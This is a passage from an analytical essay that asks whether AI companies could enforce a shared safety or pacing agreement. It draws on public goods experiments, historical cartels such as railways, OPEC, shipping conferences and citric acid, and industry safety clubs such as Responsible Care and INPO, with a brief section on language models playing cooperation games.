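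Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes, since the outsider would have earned far more than the members. But the same four people played together for 20 rounds, so members may also have refused in order to pressure the holdout, by showing that there would be no contributions to free-ride on. Average contributions fell sharply in the last round, from a peak of about 15 tokens to 11 at the lower return. We would expect this drop if some players stayed out once no later refusal could reduce their earnings, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.

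At the lower return, players in groups that could form a body contributed 10.6 tokens on average, compared with 5.0 in groups that could not, and their groups achieved 51% of the possible gain instead of 25%. At the higher return, the average contributions were 14.1 and 12.4 tokens, a difference too small to count as reliable.

Players formed a body in only 43% of rounds at the lower return and 61% at the higher one. When no body formed at the higher return, players contributed 8.5 tokens, against 12.4 in groups that never had the option of forming one, though this difference was only marginally significant. Failed negotiations may have made people less willing to contribute voluntarily. The groups that failed may also have been less cooperative from the start.

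A single firm that refuses to join could therefore do more damage than the theory of stable coalitions implies. Under that theory, the others go ahead without it as long as they gain, but these players usually preferred no agreement to one that let an outsider profit. If AI companies felt the same way about a foreign developer that would not sign, they might give up a partial agreement that would leave them all better off.

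Enforcement in this experiment was cheap and perfect. An enforcement body of four cost each member half a token per round and raised each member's income by 11.5 tokens. Members could not cheat, because the rules committed their tokens automatically. In another version with 52 participants, members could choose how much to contribute but were always penalized if they held anything back. They took longer to learn the game, but Kosfeld and colleagues found no other significant difference. An industry's inspectors would cost more and would miss some breaches.

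### Moving to where the rules are

In a 2006 study, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose between two groups. As MindBlog (2006) describes the experiment, everyone in one group shared the proceeds of contributions and nobody could punish, while members of the other could pay to penalize those who contributed little. At first, people avoided the group with penalties, but over time the whole population moved into it and cooperated strongly.

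Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The original result met all their criteria in five laboratories, and the other two found weaker results in the same direction.

The rules of these experiments explain why the results seem to contradict the theory that outsiders do best. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that nobody in such designs can free ride on other people's membership. A player who stayed in the group without penalties got nothing from the contributions made in the other group. In the Amsterdam experiment, by contrast, an outsider collected as much from the project as any member.

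An industry that wants Gürerk's result would therefore have to rely on benefits that only members receive, such as shared insurance, because a firm can gain from the industry's good reputation without joining.

Members of an agreement can avoid the cost of punishing cheats afterwards by each paying a deposit in advance, which they lose if they break the agreement. Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested this arrangement in the laboratory in 2013. In the Amsterdam game at the lower return, a member would gain 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so a deposit of more than 12 would remove the temptation if the breach were certain to be detected. If inspectors caught only half the breaches, the deposit would have to exceed 24. With deposits, members have little reason to leave punishment to each other, because none of them has to pay for it.

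A deposit cannot punish a firm that never signs, and it makes signing less attractive because an honest member might lose its money to a false accusation. The deposit is also a fixed sum, so a firm that expects to win the whole market by breaking the agreement would give up any deposit the others could afford to match.

### Language models as players

Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in these games. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the public goods game with a choice of institution, so that each model had to decide whether to spend its own resources rewarding cooperation or penalizing free riders. Some models reached and sustained high cooperation. In others, cooperation fluctuated or gradually declined, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's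 o1 series, cooperated poorly, while some models without this training cooperated well.

The reasoning models may have worked out the selfish solution to the game and played it. It is hard to be sure, because training shapes a model's behavior in many ways at once, and models have probably been trained on published descriptions of these experiments. A model that punishes free riders may be reproducing descriptions in its training data of people doing so. The models in that study are also no longer current.

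The results matter to anyone who plans to let AI agents bargain or enforce rules for a company, since agents built on different models could behave very differently. They are poor evidence of how companies themselves would behave, because a model in such a game has no owners, no competitors who could put it out of business, and no use for the tokens it spends on punishment.

### What the games leave out

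The stakes were small. Participants earned about $32 on average in Zurich, $26 in Boston and $25 in Amsterdam, including any show-up fee. People who will spend a dollar to punish a stranger may be less willing to punish when it costs a year's profit. The temptation to cheat would also grow with the stakes, so it isn't obvious how the balance between cheating and punishment would shift.

Players in Fehr and Gächter's games immediately saw exactly how much everyone contributed. Firms cannot see their rivals' safety work that clearly, and in models with imperfect information, even honest members end up punishing each other by mistake. In the games, only the group lost money when players punished or stopped contributing, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant would have a stake in which punishment its owner's competitors chose.

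Researchers can run the game with many groups and report the average, but an industry is a single group. Of the ten Zurich groups that stayed together and could punish, eight reached full or nearly full cooperation by the last round. The other two averaged 13.5 and 10.5 tokens out of 20, under the same rules and with the same kind of people. Even if companies behaved like those students, the average of 18.2 tokens would be a poor guide to how a particular set of four or five firms would behave.

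In these games, a player who was cheated lost some tokens but started the next round with 20 new ones, on equal terms with the cheat. But in a technology race, a firm that cheats may be too far ahead to catch by the time the others respond. These games had no final prize, and the AI race game described in the previous section had one but no way to punish, so neither kind of game shows whether people would pay to punish a leader who might be about to win.

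Finally, the players in these experiments decided alone, within minutes and with their own money, and anger seems to have driven much of the punishment. A company needs approval from its lawyers and finance department before it can punish a rival, and by then the anger may have passed. A company may also be more patient than a student player and better able to see the value of a reputation for punishing. A founder who controls the votes might still act on anger, but a chief executive who answers to shareholders would need to justify the expense to them.

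## Evidence from the history of price cartels

Price cartels provide evidence that laboratory experiments cannot, because companies had to decide whether to give up large profits to punish a rival. Some cartels operated openly where price-fixing was legal. Others operated in secret, and prosecutors later collected evidence about them.

### Railways and their price wars

In the early 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast fixed their rates through the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time. The committee set an official rate and allotted each railway a share of the traffic out of Chicago (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*). It had three to five members at any one time.

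Newspapers published statistics on the cartel every week, so a railway soon knew if it was carrying less grain than it expected, but it had more trouble telling why. A rival might have given shippers a secret discount, or the grain might have gone by ship across the Great Lakes, which was slower but cheaper whenever the lakes were free of ice.

Between January 1880 and April 1886, the railways' official rate ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds. Weak demand or low costs can reduce rates without a price war. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) tested whether changes in demand and cost alone could explain the movements, and rejected that explanation. The prices fitted a pattern in which the railways switched between cooperating and competing.

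The table gives the number of weeks in which the cartel held together, according to reports from the time and according to Porter's statistical method.

| Year | Weeks studied | Stable weeks, from reports at the time | Stable weeks, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
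| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

The two counts differ, especially for 1885, but even by Porter's count the railways were in a price war a quarter of the time. If the members of a safety agreement suspended their precautions as often as the railways abandoned their agreed rates, the public would be unprotected one week in four.

*Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) examined what triggered these wars, including whether they were punishments for cheating. Ellison built four measures of suspicious behaviour from the traffic of individual railways, such as one member carrying an unusually large share. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that any of these behaviours triggered a war, but did find that unexpected changes in demand triggered them. Using grain prices in New York, Mariuzzo and Walsh similarly found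 that wars tended to begin when grain traders' expectations had turned out to be wrong.

Green and Porter's model predicts roughly this, because firms that cannot tell cheating from bad luck have to start price wars after both. Ellison concluded that his estimates gave that theory "some support". The wars may have deterred cheating so well that only bad luck set them off. But the same pattern could appear if surprises made the railways fall out, with no plan to punish anyone. In their survey of cartel research, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) note that economists have struggled to tell price wars that keep a cartel going from those that mark its collapse.

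*Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that the entry of new firms helped to explain cuts in the official rate, as did unexpected changes in demand. The Chicago and Atlantic Railway entered in mid-1883. By Porter's estimate, the cartel was stable in 171 of the 208 weeks from 1880 to 1883, but in only 59 of the 104 weeks in 1884 and 1885. The timing is consistent with entry weakening the cartel, but one newcomer is too little evidence to establish the cause.

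That study also found that the railways tended to cut their official rate in the weeks before the lakes reopened. A well-run cartel might have done the same, because shippers would soon have the cheaper option of sending goods by water. Some of the price cuts that look like price wars may therefore have been sensible adjustments that every member accepted.

### Sugar refiners who seldom retaliated

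American sugar refiners could better track what their rivals were doing because they met every week. They formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, at the end of 1927, and it operated until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of its meetings in a 2001 article.

Members of the Sugar Institute agreed to announce their prices openly and stick to them, without secret concessions to favoured buyers. They also made their business practices more uniform, so that hidden price cuts would be easier to spot. Genesove and Mullin concluded that this was enough to raise prices, even though the Institute did not fix prices or output.

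Some refiners still cheated. The others discussed accusations at their meetings and tried to establish whether a refiner had really broken the rules. A refiner could also explain an unusual move before its rivals mistook it for cheating. When members did find cheating, they retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling agents. Enforcement therefore cost them little, and the agreement survived the cheating.

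Some refiners cheated deliberately, but no general price war followed. The simplest theories don't predict this, because in them nobody cheats on purpose. The refiners may have found that a small breach cost them less than fighting over it, or they may have trusted that cheating would stay small because any large discount would soon be discovered.

At the meetings, members also settled what counted as a breach by interpreting and adapting their rules as new cases came up. AI companies that agreed on pacing could hold similar meetings to settle such questions before anyone retaliated.

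The sugar industry had been much harsher towards outsiders. Other work by Genesove and Mullin, cited in Scott Morton's *Entry and Predation* (1996), showed that the Sugar Trust, which dominated American sugar refining in the late 1800s, had sold below cost. They argued that it was trying to drive out recent entrants.

### Saudi Arabia stops holding back

The members of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, began limiting each other's output in 1982. Many sold more than their limit or gave discounts, and producers outside OPEC, such as Britain and Mexico, were expanding. Saudi Arabia kept the price up by cutting its own output. The other members' cheating therefore reduced Saudi Arabia's sales, which fell from about 10 million barrels a day in the early 1980s to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985.

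Later that year Saudi Arabia gave up this role. It offered refiners contracts that tied the price of crude oil to the value of the products they made from it. This protected the refiners' profit, and Saudi sales recovered quickly. The world price fell by about half.

The table compares this episode with 2014–16, when Saudi Arabia again let the price fall. The figures are rounded annual averages. The last column is output multiplied by the price of Brent, a widely used benchmark crude. It overstates export revenue because Saudi Arabia uses some of its oil at home, but it shows the scale of the change.

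| Year | Saudi crude output, million barrels a day | Price per barrel | Value of the year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3.4 | $28 | $35 billion |
| 1986 | 4.9 | $14 | $25 billion |
| 2014 | 9.7 | $99 | $350 billion |
| 2016 | 10.5 | $44 | $170 billion |

The price war cost Saudi Arabia more than a quarter of the value of its output compared with 1985 as a whole, but nothing compared with the summer of 1985. That summer it produced a little over 2 million barrels a day at $28 a barrel, worth roughly $60 million a day, against almost $70 million a day in 1986. It had held back production for so long that a price war was no worse for it than continuing to cooperate. By contrast, a country that kept its output steady through the price war lost about half its revenue.

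A threat to abandon restraint becomes easier to believe as restraint becomes less valuable to the firm making the threat, which is also why matching is a credible threat in the example of firms A and B. Saudi Arabia had warned the other OPEC members to keep to their limits, but they had reason to doubt the warning while Saudi Arabia was still earning more by cutting its output than it would have earned in a price war.

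In December 1986 OPEC agreed on new output limits and a target price of $18 a barrel, far below the old price. The agreement survived, but the price war had done more to end Saudi Arabia's role in making up for other members' cheating than to stop the cheating, which continued in later years.

Levenstein and Suslow describe work on how one large producer can help a cartel by cutting its own output in bad times or by acting as its enforcer. In a safety agreement, the company that holds back the most would be in a position like Saudi Arabia's in OPEC. If the other companies rely on its restraint while they race, its threat to stop holding back may be the only strong threat available, but it may not carry out that threat until it has lost most of its lead.

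### When the undercutters never signed

In 2014 the producers taking Saudi Arabia's customers were mainly outside OPEC. American companies had learned to extract oil from shale rock at a profit, and they had made no commitments to OPEC. When the price of oil began to fall that year, OPEC decided in November not to cut its output.

The oil price dropped from over $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016. American crude output fell by about 1 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth, from its 2015 peak, and many drilling companies went bankrupt. The price drop also halved the value of Saudi Arabia's output, and the country's foreign reserves fell from over $700 billion to less than $550 billion by the end of 2016.

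OPEC then went back to cutting production. Russia and several other non-members joined the cuts at the end of 2016, but the American companies did not, and by late 2017 American output had passed its earlier peak. The companies that survived the price war had learned to drill more cheaply during it.

Low prices had hurt both Russia and the shale companies, but Russia's government could promise to limit output, while no one could make that promise for hundreds of competing American companies. A price war can push an outsider into an agreement only if the outsider is able to join. Saudi Arabia may not have meant to punish the shale companies at all. It may have concluded that if it cut its own output, they would fill the gap, and it would lose customers without raising the price for long.

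### Shipping lines and the newcomers they fought

The richest record of how a cartel treats outsiders comes from British shipping. Lines that ran regular services on the same route formed cartels called conferences. Scott Morton studied three of them, which served South Africa, India and the Far East between 1879 and 1929. A conference had roughly five to fifteen members. It fixed freight rates, sailing schedules, and each line's ports and share of the cargo.

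Members had little opportunity to cheat. A line could not add ships without the others noticing, and secret discounts tended to leak because the brokers who arranged the cargo often worked for several lines. Many lines also paid part of their freight revenue, typically half, into a common fund, which the conference divided according to agreed shares. A line that won extra cargo with a secret discount had to put the same part of that revenue into the fund. The histories that Scott Morton read suggest that cheating by members was not a significant problem.

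Members sometimes left to get a better deal. In 1886 the Clan Line wanted to carry more of the tea from Calcutta. When the other members of its shipping conference refused, it left and made its own arrangements with plantations. By the summer of 1887 the conference had given in and increased Clan's share. Lines also paid one another to settle disputes. After Clan entered the tea trade, for example, the shipping company P&O paid it £2,000 a year not to carry passengers.

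The conferences defended themselves against outsiders partly with a deferred rebate, which returned about 10% of a merchant's freight charges for six months only if the merchant shipped exclusively with the conference for those six months and another six or nine. A merchant who tried a newcomer's ships could lose a tenth of a year's freight bill. Members of a safety agreement could copy this without lowering their precautions, by offering loyal customers a discount that they would lose if they bought from a careless outsider. But this would harm careful newcomers just as much as careless ones.

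Some shipping lines entered anyway. Scott Morton found 47 such entries on the three routes, and the conference started a price war in response to 14 of them.

| Conference's response | Newcomers | Joined the conference | Left the route | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| No price war | 33 | 28 | 4 | 1 |

The four newcomers that left without a fight had made deals in which each side stayed out of the other's territory.

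A typical war lasted about three months and halved the freight rate to the ports the newcomer served. Some lasted only days. The table gives four examples, with prices in the units Scott Morton reported.

| Newcomer | Route and year | Price before | Price during the war | Price after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Lloyd | Bombay, 1881 | 20 rupees | 5 rupees | 20 rupees | Joined |
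| Indian Mutual | Calcutta, 1891 | 258 pence | 90 pence | Unknown | Left |
| NYK | Yokohama, 1896 | 480 pence | 300 pence | 384 pence | Joined |
| Houston | South Africa, 1902 | 510 pence | 192 pence | Unknown | Left |

In some cases prices plunged and then rose within weeks, although no ships had left the route. Prices often returned to exactly their old level when the conference admitted the newcomer. Ordinary supply and demand don't explain this well. Scott Morton lacked detailed cost figures for the lines, so she could not show that they sold below cost, but the members' letters leave little doubt about what they wanted.

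### Who gets punished

The conferences mostly fought weak newcomers. In Scott Morton's age breakdown, which omits one of the 47, they started wars against 8 of the 13 firms less than five years old but only 6 of the 33 older ones. After allowing for other differences, she estimated that being young raised the chance of a war by about 36 percentage points. Wars were less likely against lines with large fleets and on routes where trade was growing, perhaps because a conference on a growing route gave up more profit by fighting and could more easily make room for another line.

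The number of ships a newcomer put on the route did not reliably affect whether the conference started a price war. That is surprising if the wars were punishments, because a newcomer with more ships took more business from the members. Scott Morton concluded that the conferences were trying to outlast newcomers with less money, which she called the "long purse" explanation.

Social connections seem to have mattered as well. Newcomers whose owners had high social status were 40% less likely to face a price war than those whose owners had low status (Podolny and Scott Morton 1999, *Social Status, Entry and Predation*). The conferences may have trusted high-status owners to cooperate, or may have been reluctant to fight people they knew.

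These results suggest that if members of a safety agreement punish only the firms they can beat, they will fight a small new company and make terms with a rich one, even if the rich one is more dangerous. In the AI industry, the companies most able to do damage are also among those best able to survive a price war. An outside body that decided whom to punish could correct for this if it were willing to take on the strongest firm.

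Scott Morton found little sign that the conferences fought to maintain a reputation. If they had, a war might have become more likely as memories of the previous one faded, but the time since the last war had no reliable effect. She acknowledges that the conferences could have firmly established a reputation before the period she studied.

### How the shipping lines divided the cost

The members of a conference had to agree on who would bear the losses. Scott Morton reproduces letters and minutes from 1903 about the Strick Line's attempt to break into the Bombay trade. In May the British India line offered to carry goods from Bombay to the Persian Gulf at about a third of the rate the other lines charged from Manchester. In July the conference agreed to quote very low rates until Strick's next ship had left Manchester, and then to reconsider. Its aim was "specially punishing Strick by making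 him take unremunerative rates".

The conference limited the cost by cutting its rates around a single sailing. In 1894 the South African conference had likewise responded to a German line's entry into one port by cutting rates there only on fertilizer and machinery. A company that sells to many customers can do the same by offering low prices only to those an undercutter is trying to win.

By late August 1903 the Bombay conference's members were divided over how to deal with Strick. One proposal would have let him run a monthly service from Newport, in Wales, to Bombay if he withdrew from the Persian Gulf. C. W. Cayzer of the Clan Line objected that this would help the lines in the Gulf trade and do nothing for those sailing from Liverpool to Bombay. He wanted to repel Strick and, if the attack continued, to retaliate in the Gulf. Both a price war and a settlement would have helped some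 members at the expense of others.

Scott Morton considers this kind of disagreement one of the conferences' main difficulties. Member lines often resolved it by paying one another directly, so that no line bore an unfair share of the losses. An agreement without a way to make such payments would be more exposed to second-order free riding by members who were losing no customers.

### Citric acid and the Chinese producers

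Shipping conferences could eventually admit the lines they failed to drive out, but a secret cartel has a harder time with outsiders it can't easily bring in. In 1991 the main Western makers of citric acid, which is used in soft drinks and detergents, began fixing prices. They were Archer Daniels Midland, Jungbunzlauer, Hoffmann-La Roche and Bayer's subsidiary Haarmann & Reimer. Cerestar joined in 1992.

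Members of the citric acid cartel set target prices and gave each firm a sales quota. They reported their sales to one another, and a firm that sold more than its quota was supposed to buy citric acid from those that had sold less. These purchases removed much of the profit from overselling and compensated the firms it hurt, so members could deal with a breach without lowering prices for everyone. The arrangement resembles the payments that theorists suggest as a punishment firms would have no reason to renegotiate.

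Chinese producers were outside the cartel, and its higher prices made exporting more attractive to them. As customers switched to them, the cartel's members offered low prices to the customers they had lost and tried to keep prices up for everyone else. This limited the cost of the price war, but the Chinese firms kept selling, and the cartel's price became harder to maintain.

In June 1995, American investigators raided Archer Daniels Midland over a different product, the animal feed additive lysine. The citric acid cartel ended at about the same time, so nobody knows how much longer it would have withstood the Chinese producers. Archer Daniels Midland later paid a $30 million fine in the United States for its part in the citric acid cartel, and in 2001 the European Commission fined the five firms about €135 million in total.

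The vitamin makers Roche and BASF worried that Coors, an American producer of vitamin B2, would export its surplus and upset their cartel. They agreed that Roche would buy 155 tonnes from Coors in 1993, half of Coors's capacity, and that BASF would share the burden by buying 43 tonnes from Roche. Buying off an outsider in this way works when its capacity is limited and easy to measure. If a group of AI companies paid an outsider to do less AI development, they would have trouble checking how much it was doing, and other companies might start racing in the hope of being paid to stop.

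### How long cartels lasted and what ended them

The five cases are well known partly because economists found them interesting, so they may not be typical. Across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades.

Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels ended most often because new competitors entered or members disagreed over how to adjust the agreement as conditions changed, and only occasionally because of cheating. Many price wars began as bargaining over market shares, much like the Clan Line's campaign for more of the tea trade. But most studies of large numbers of cartels have trouble identifying why a particular one failed, so this ranking of causes relies heavily on histories of individual cartels.

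Cartel members can become better at bargaining with experience, and in some industries firms formed one cartel after another, each lasting longer than the one before. But entry becomes more likely as a cartel ages, because outsiders have had longer to respond to high prices.

A safety agreement may attract fewer newcomers than a price cartel. A cartel raises the price for every customer, so outsiders can win business by charging less. They have much less room to do this when a precaution adds little to a product's price. An agreement to pace AI development is more like a price cartel, because customers who want a more capable model than the members will release have a reason to look elsewhere, and investors have a reason to fund a company that will build it.

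Successful cartels used price wars and payments between members to deal with cheating, but they preferred to prevent it. They set up joint sales agencies, or had members report regularly to each other or to a third party. Many also separated the executives who set policy from the lower-level managers who handled monitoring and day-to-day negotiations. In industries with many firms, successful cartels nearly always relied on a trade association.

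In a later study of international cartels that authorities had caught, published in 2011, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a scheme for compensating members were less likely to break up on their own, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation might destroy trust, but a cartel already in trouble would also have more cheating to retaliate against, so the result doesn't show whether punishment causes collapse.

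In the American bromine industry before the First World War, firms explicitly threatened price wars to get their rivals to cooperate, and their letters show that these threats were crucial to securing cooperation. A cartel may therefore depend on threats that it rarely carries out.

### Threats that leave no trace

The main obstacle to learning from this history is that when a cartel's threats work, its price records look the same as those of a cartel whose members never wanted to cheat. In both cases, nobody cheats and nobody starts a price war. Counting price wars can show how often deterrence may have failed, but not how often it succeeded. Only documents such as the bromine firms' letters can reveal a threat that worked, and few cartels left such letters.

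The same gap affects the shipping study. Scott Morton could examine only lines that had entered a route, so her data omit any that stayed away because they feared a price war. The 47 newcomers therefore include an unusually large share of firms that thought they could survive a price war or negotiate their way in. The conferences may have deterred many weaker lines, or hardly any.

Another problem, Levenstein and Suslow warn, is that we don't know whether the secret cartels that prosecutors uncovered were similar to those that escaped notice. A cartel whose members kept every promise and left no resentful insider might never have come to light, in which case the known cartels would make cheating look more common than it was. A secret cartel that collapsed within weeks might also have escaped notice, which would make cartels seem to last longer on average than they did.

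Evidence on legal cartels isn't limited to those that prosecutors caught, so the railways and the shipping conferences may be better guides to an open safety agreement. Both used price wars as a regular tool. An illegal cartel has an extra reason to avoid price wars, because a sudden collapse in prices can draw the attention of customers and investigators. Companies that had publicly announced their agreement would not have this concern.

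Levenstein and Suslow point out that some cartels existed on paper for years with hardly any lasting effect on prices. Economists can check whether a cartel had an effect by looking at prices. It is harder to check whether a safety pledge changed anything, because a year without an accident may be due to the pledge, to precautions the firms would have taken anyway, or to luck.

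## Evidence from industry safety clubs

American chemical plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year since 1987. This has let researchers compare companies that joined the industry's safety programme with those that did not.

Operators of nuclear power plants, clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh and companies that make synthetic DNA have also formed safety clubs. The four clubs differ greatly in who checks the members and what happens to those that cheat.

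### Why competitors police one another

Safety clubs tend to form after an accident at one firm has hurt the others. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

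A shared reputation gives competitors a reason to care about each other's precautions. Suppose one of ten firms can save 3 a year by neglecting maintenance, which raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points a year. A disaster would cost each of the ten firms 50 in lost business. The firm neglects its maintenance because it saves 3 a year and expects to lose only 1, but the other nine firms expect to lose 9 a year between them.

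If policing the careless firm costs 2 a year, the other nine firms would gain a lot by splitting the cost, but none would pay it alone. A shared reputation therefore makes punishment worthwhile for the group, but each firm still has a reason to leave the punishing to others (second-order free riding). The shared reputation also does little to restrain the careless firm directly, since most of the damage falls on the other firms.

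Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes emerged only in industries that the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Associations in other industries had no such reason to regulate their members, and firms can often benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it.

King and Lenox point to a weakness in this motive. A fishing village has to catch fewer fish to protect the stock it depends on. Chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

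### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 member firms, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 recommended practices on matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning.

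The codes required firms to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but the code did not specify an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

Each member sent the association an annual self-assessment signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote. Its board consisted of executives from chemical firms, and antitrust law limited the penalties they could impose on competitors. The association relied on an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", embarrassing slow members at meetings and offering them help.

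A firm outside the programme could benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without paying for it, but it had to defend its own record, while a careless member could point to the programme. King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance, because after an accident a company could show that it had been following accepted practice. This protection is most valuable to the firms with the worst records.

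According to *Voluntary Codes*, chemical associations in many countries outside the United States did not make Responsible Care a condition of membership. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found that the programme suffered from collective action problems.

### What the emissions data showed

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

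The researchers weighted each chemical by the size of spill that a company must report, because adding up pounds of emissions would treat all chemicals as equally harmful. Chemicals with smaller reportable spills counted more, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then estimated what a plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

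Firms were more likely to belong if they were dirtier, larger or more concentrated on chemicals, or if their names or brands were familiar to a sample of business students. This fits the idea that companies join because they have more to lose from the industry's reputation, or more to hide.

Members did not improve faster than other firms after joining. In the main comparisons, which allowed for size, starting emissions and other measured differences, they improved more slowly. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, other firms improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One interpretation is that the programme put more pressure on outsiders than on members.

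The finding that members did worse is less secure than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox ran another test comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between members and others, the gap became statistically insignificant. But that test relies on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox's models also explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, partly because a plant's emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when it installs new equipment.

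Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. If so, they looked dirtier in 1990 than they were and had less room to improve. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period, so slower improvement did not mean members were getting worse.

### Pollution and accidents

Economists later used data on individual plants from 1988 to 2001 to match members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. They found that the programme raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16%. This result is less favourable to the programme than King and Lenox's.

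Participation had the opposite effect on accidents, reducing them by about three a year per 100 plants, or roughly two-thirds. The effect was even larger for the kinds of accident that the codes addressed.

Safer companies might be the ones that join Responsible Care, so to estimate its effect on accidents, the economists needed a factor that pushes firms to join but doesn't otherwise affect their accidents. They used the pressure that regulators were putting on firms over pollution. If that pressure also made managers more careful about safety in general, the method credits Responsible Care with improvements that regulators caused. This is a concern because the estimated two-thirds cut in accidents is large, particularly for a programme that had no penalties.

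Both results could be right. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company, so members had a strong shared interest in preventing accidents. Routine emissions attract less attention, even though the government published the figures. The process safety codes may also have been easier to turn into specific procedures than a general promise to reduce waste. Whatever the reason, a club's effect on one danger is poor evidence about its effect on another.

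### What outside certification changed

The association responded to criticism by bringing in outsiders to check its members. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quoted the association's representative as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme would include third-party checks. Later in the decade, the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems.

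Andrew King has since cited, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He says successful programmes have in common pressure from governments or campaigners, impartial checks on members, and a forum for changing the rules.

Certification made it harder for a member to report its own compliance while doing nothing. But auditors of a management system check that a company has procedures for setting and reviewing its goals, and a company with excellent procedures can still set modest goals. The plant-level studies end in 2001, before certification began, so they can't show whether it made plants cleaner or safer.

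Some evidence suggests that penalties affect who joins. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes, and suggested that explicit sanctions, such as expulsion, can keep a programme from filling up with poor performers. A company that wants the label without the effort has less reason to join a club that might publicly expel it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes three problems: poor performers may be keener to join, members may stop trying once they are in, and outsiders may benefit without contributing.

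### Nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, but the plant's owner had $300 million of insurance to cover it. Later that year, American utilities with nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every utility with a working reactor joined.

INPO's members promised to meet its standards for running a plant and to let it inspect them. Its inspection teams combine permanent staff with engineers on loan from other utilities and visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch people work, write a confidential report for the utility and grade the plant. At an annual conference, INPO has shown the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, so executives with badly run plants have had their poor results exposed to the peers whose opinion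 matters most to them.

Poor grades also cost money, because the mutual insurer that the utilities own considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The insurer covers damage to plants and the cost of buying power while a reactor is out of action, and it requires its customers to belong to INPO. This makes the insurance a club good that members can't easily find elsewhere. Federal law ties the utilities together further, because all reactor owners have to contribute to paying the public's claims after a sufficiently large accident.

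Undercutting was hardly possible when INPO began. Most utilities were regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices largely based on costs, so a utility could not win its neighbour's customers by spending less on safety. An outsider would also have needed insurance and a federal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the effect and the limits of these pressures. For several years, INPO had criticized how the Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant, without getting the changes it wanted. On 31 March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was at fault, and the top executives left in 1988. The reactors restarted in 1989.

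Peach Bottom's managers had put up with inspections, bad grades and embarrassment among their peers before the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. The company then lost the plant's output for two years. The board evidently took INPO's criticism more seriously once the regulator had acted, although it might have replaced the executives anyway.

INPO can call on the regulator but seldom has. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, which led to a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the main study of INPO, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Members knew that the regulator might step in if they ignored their peers.

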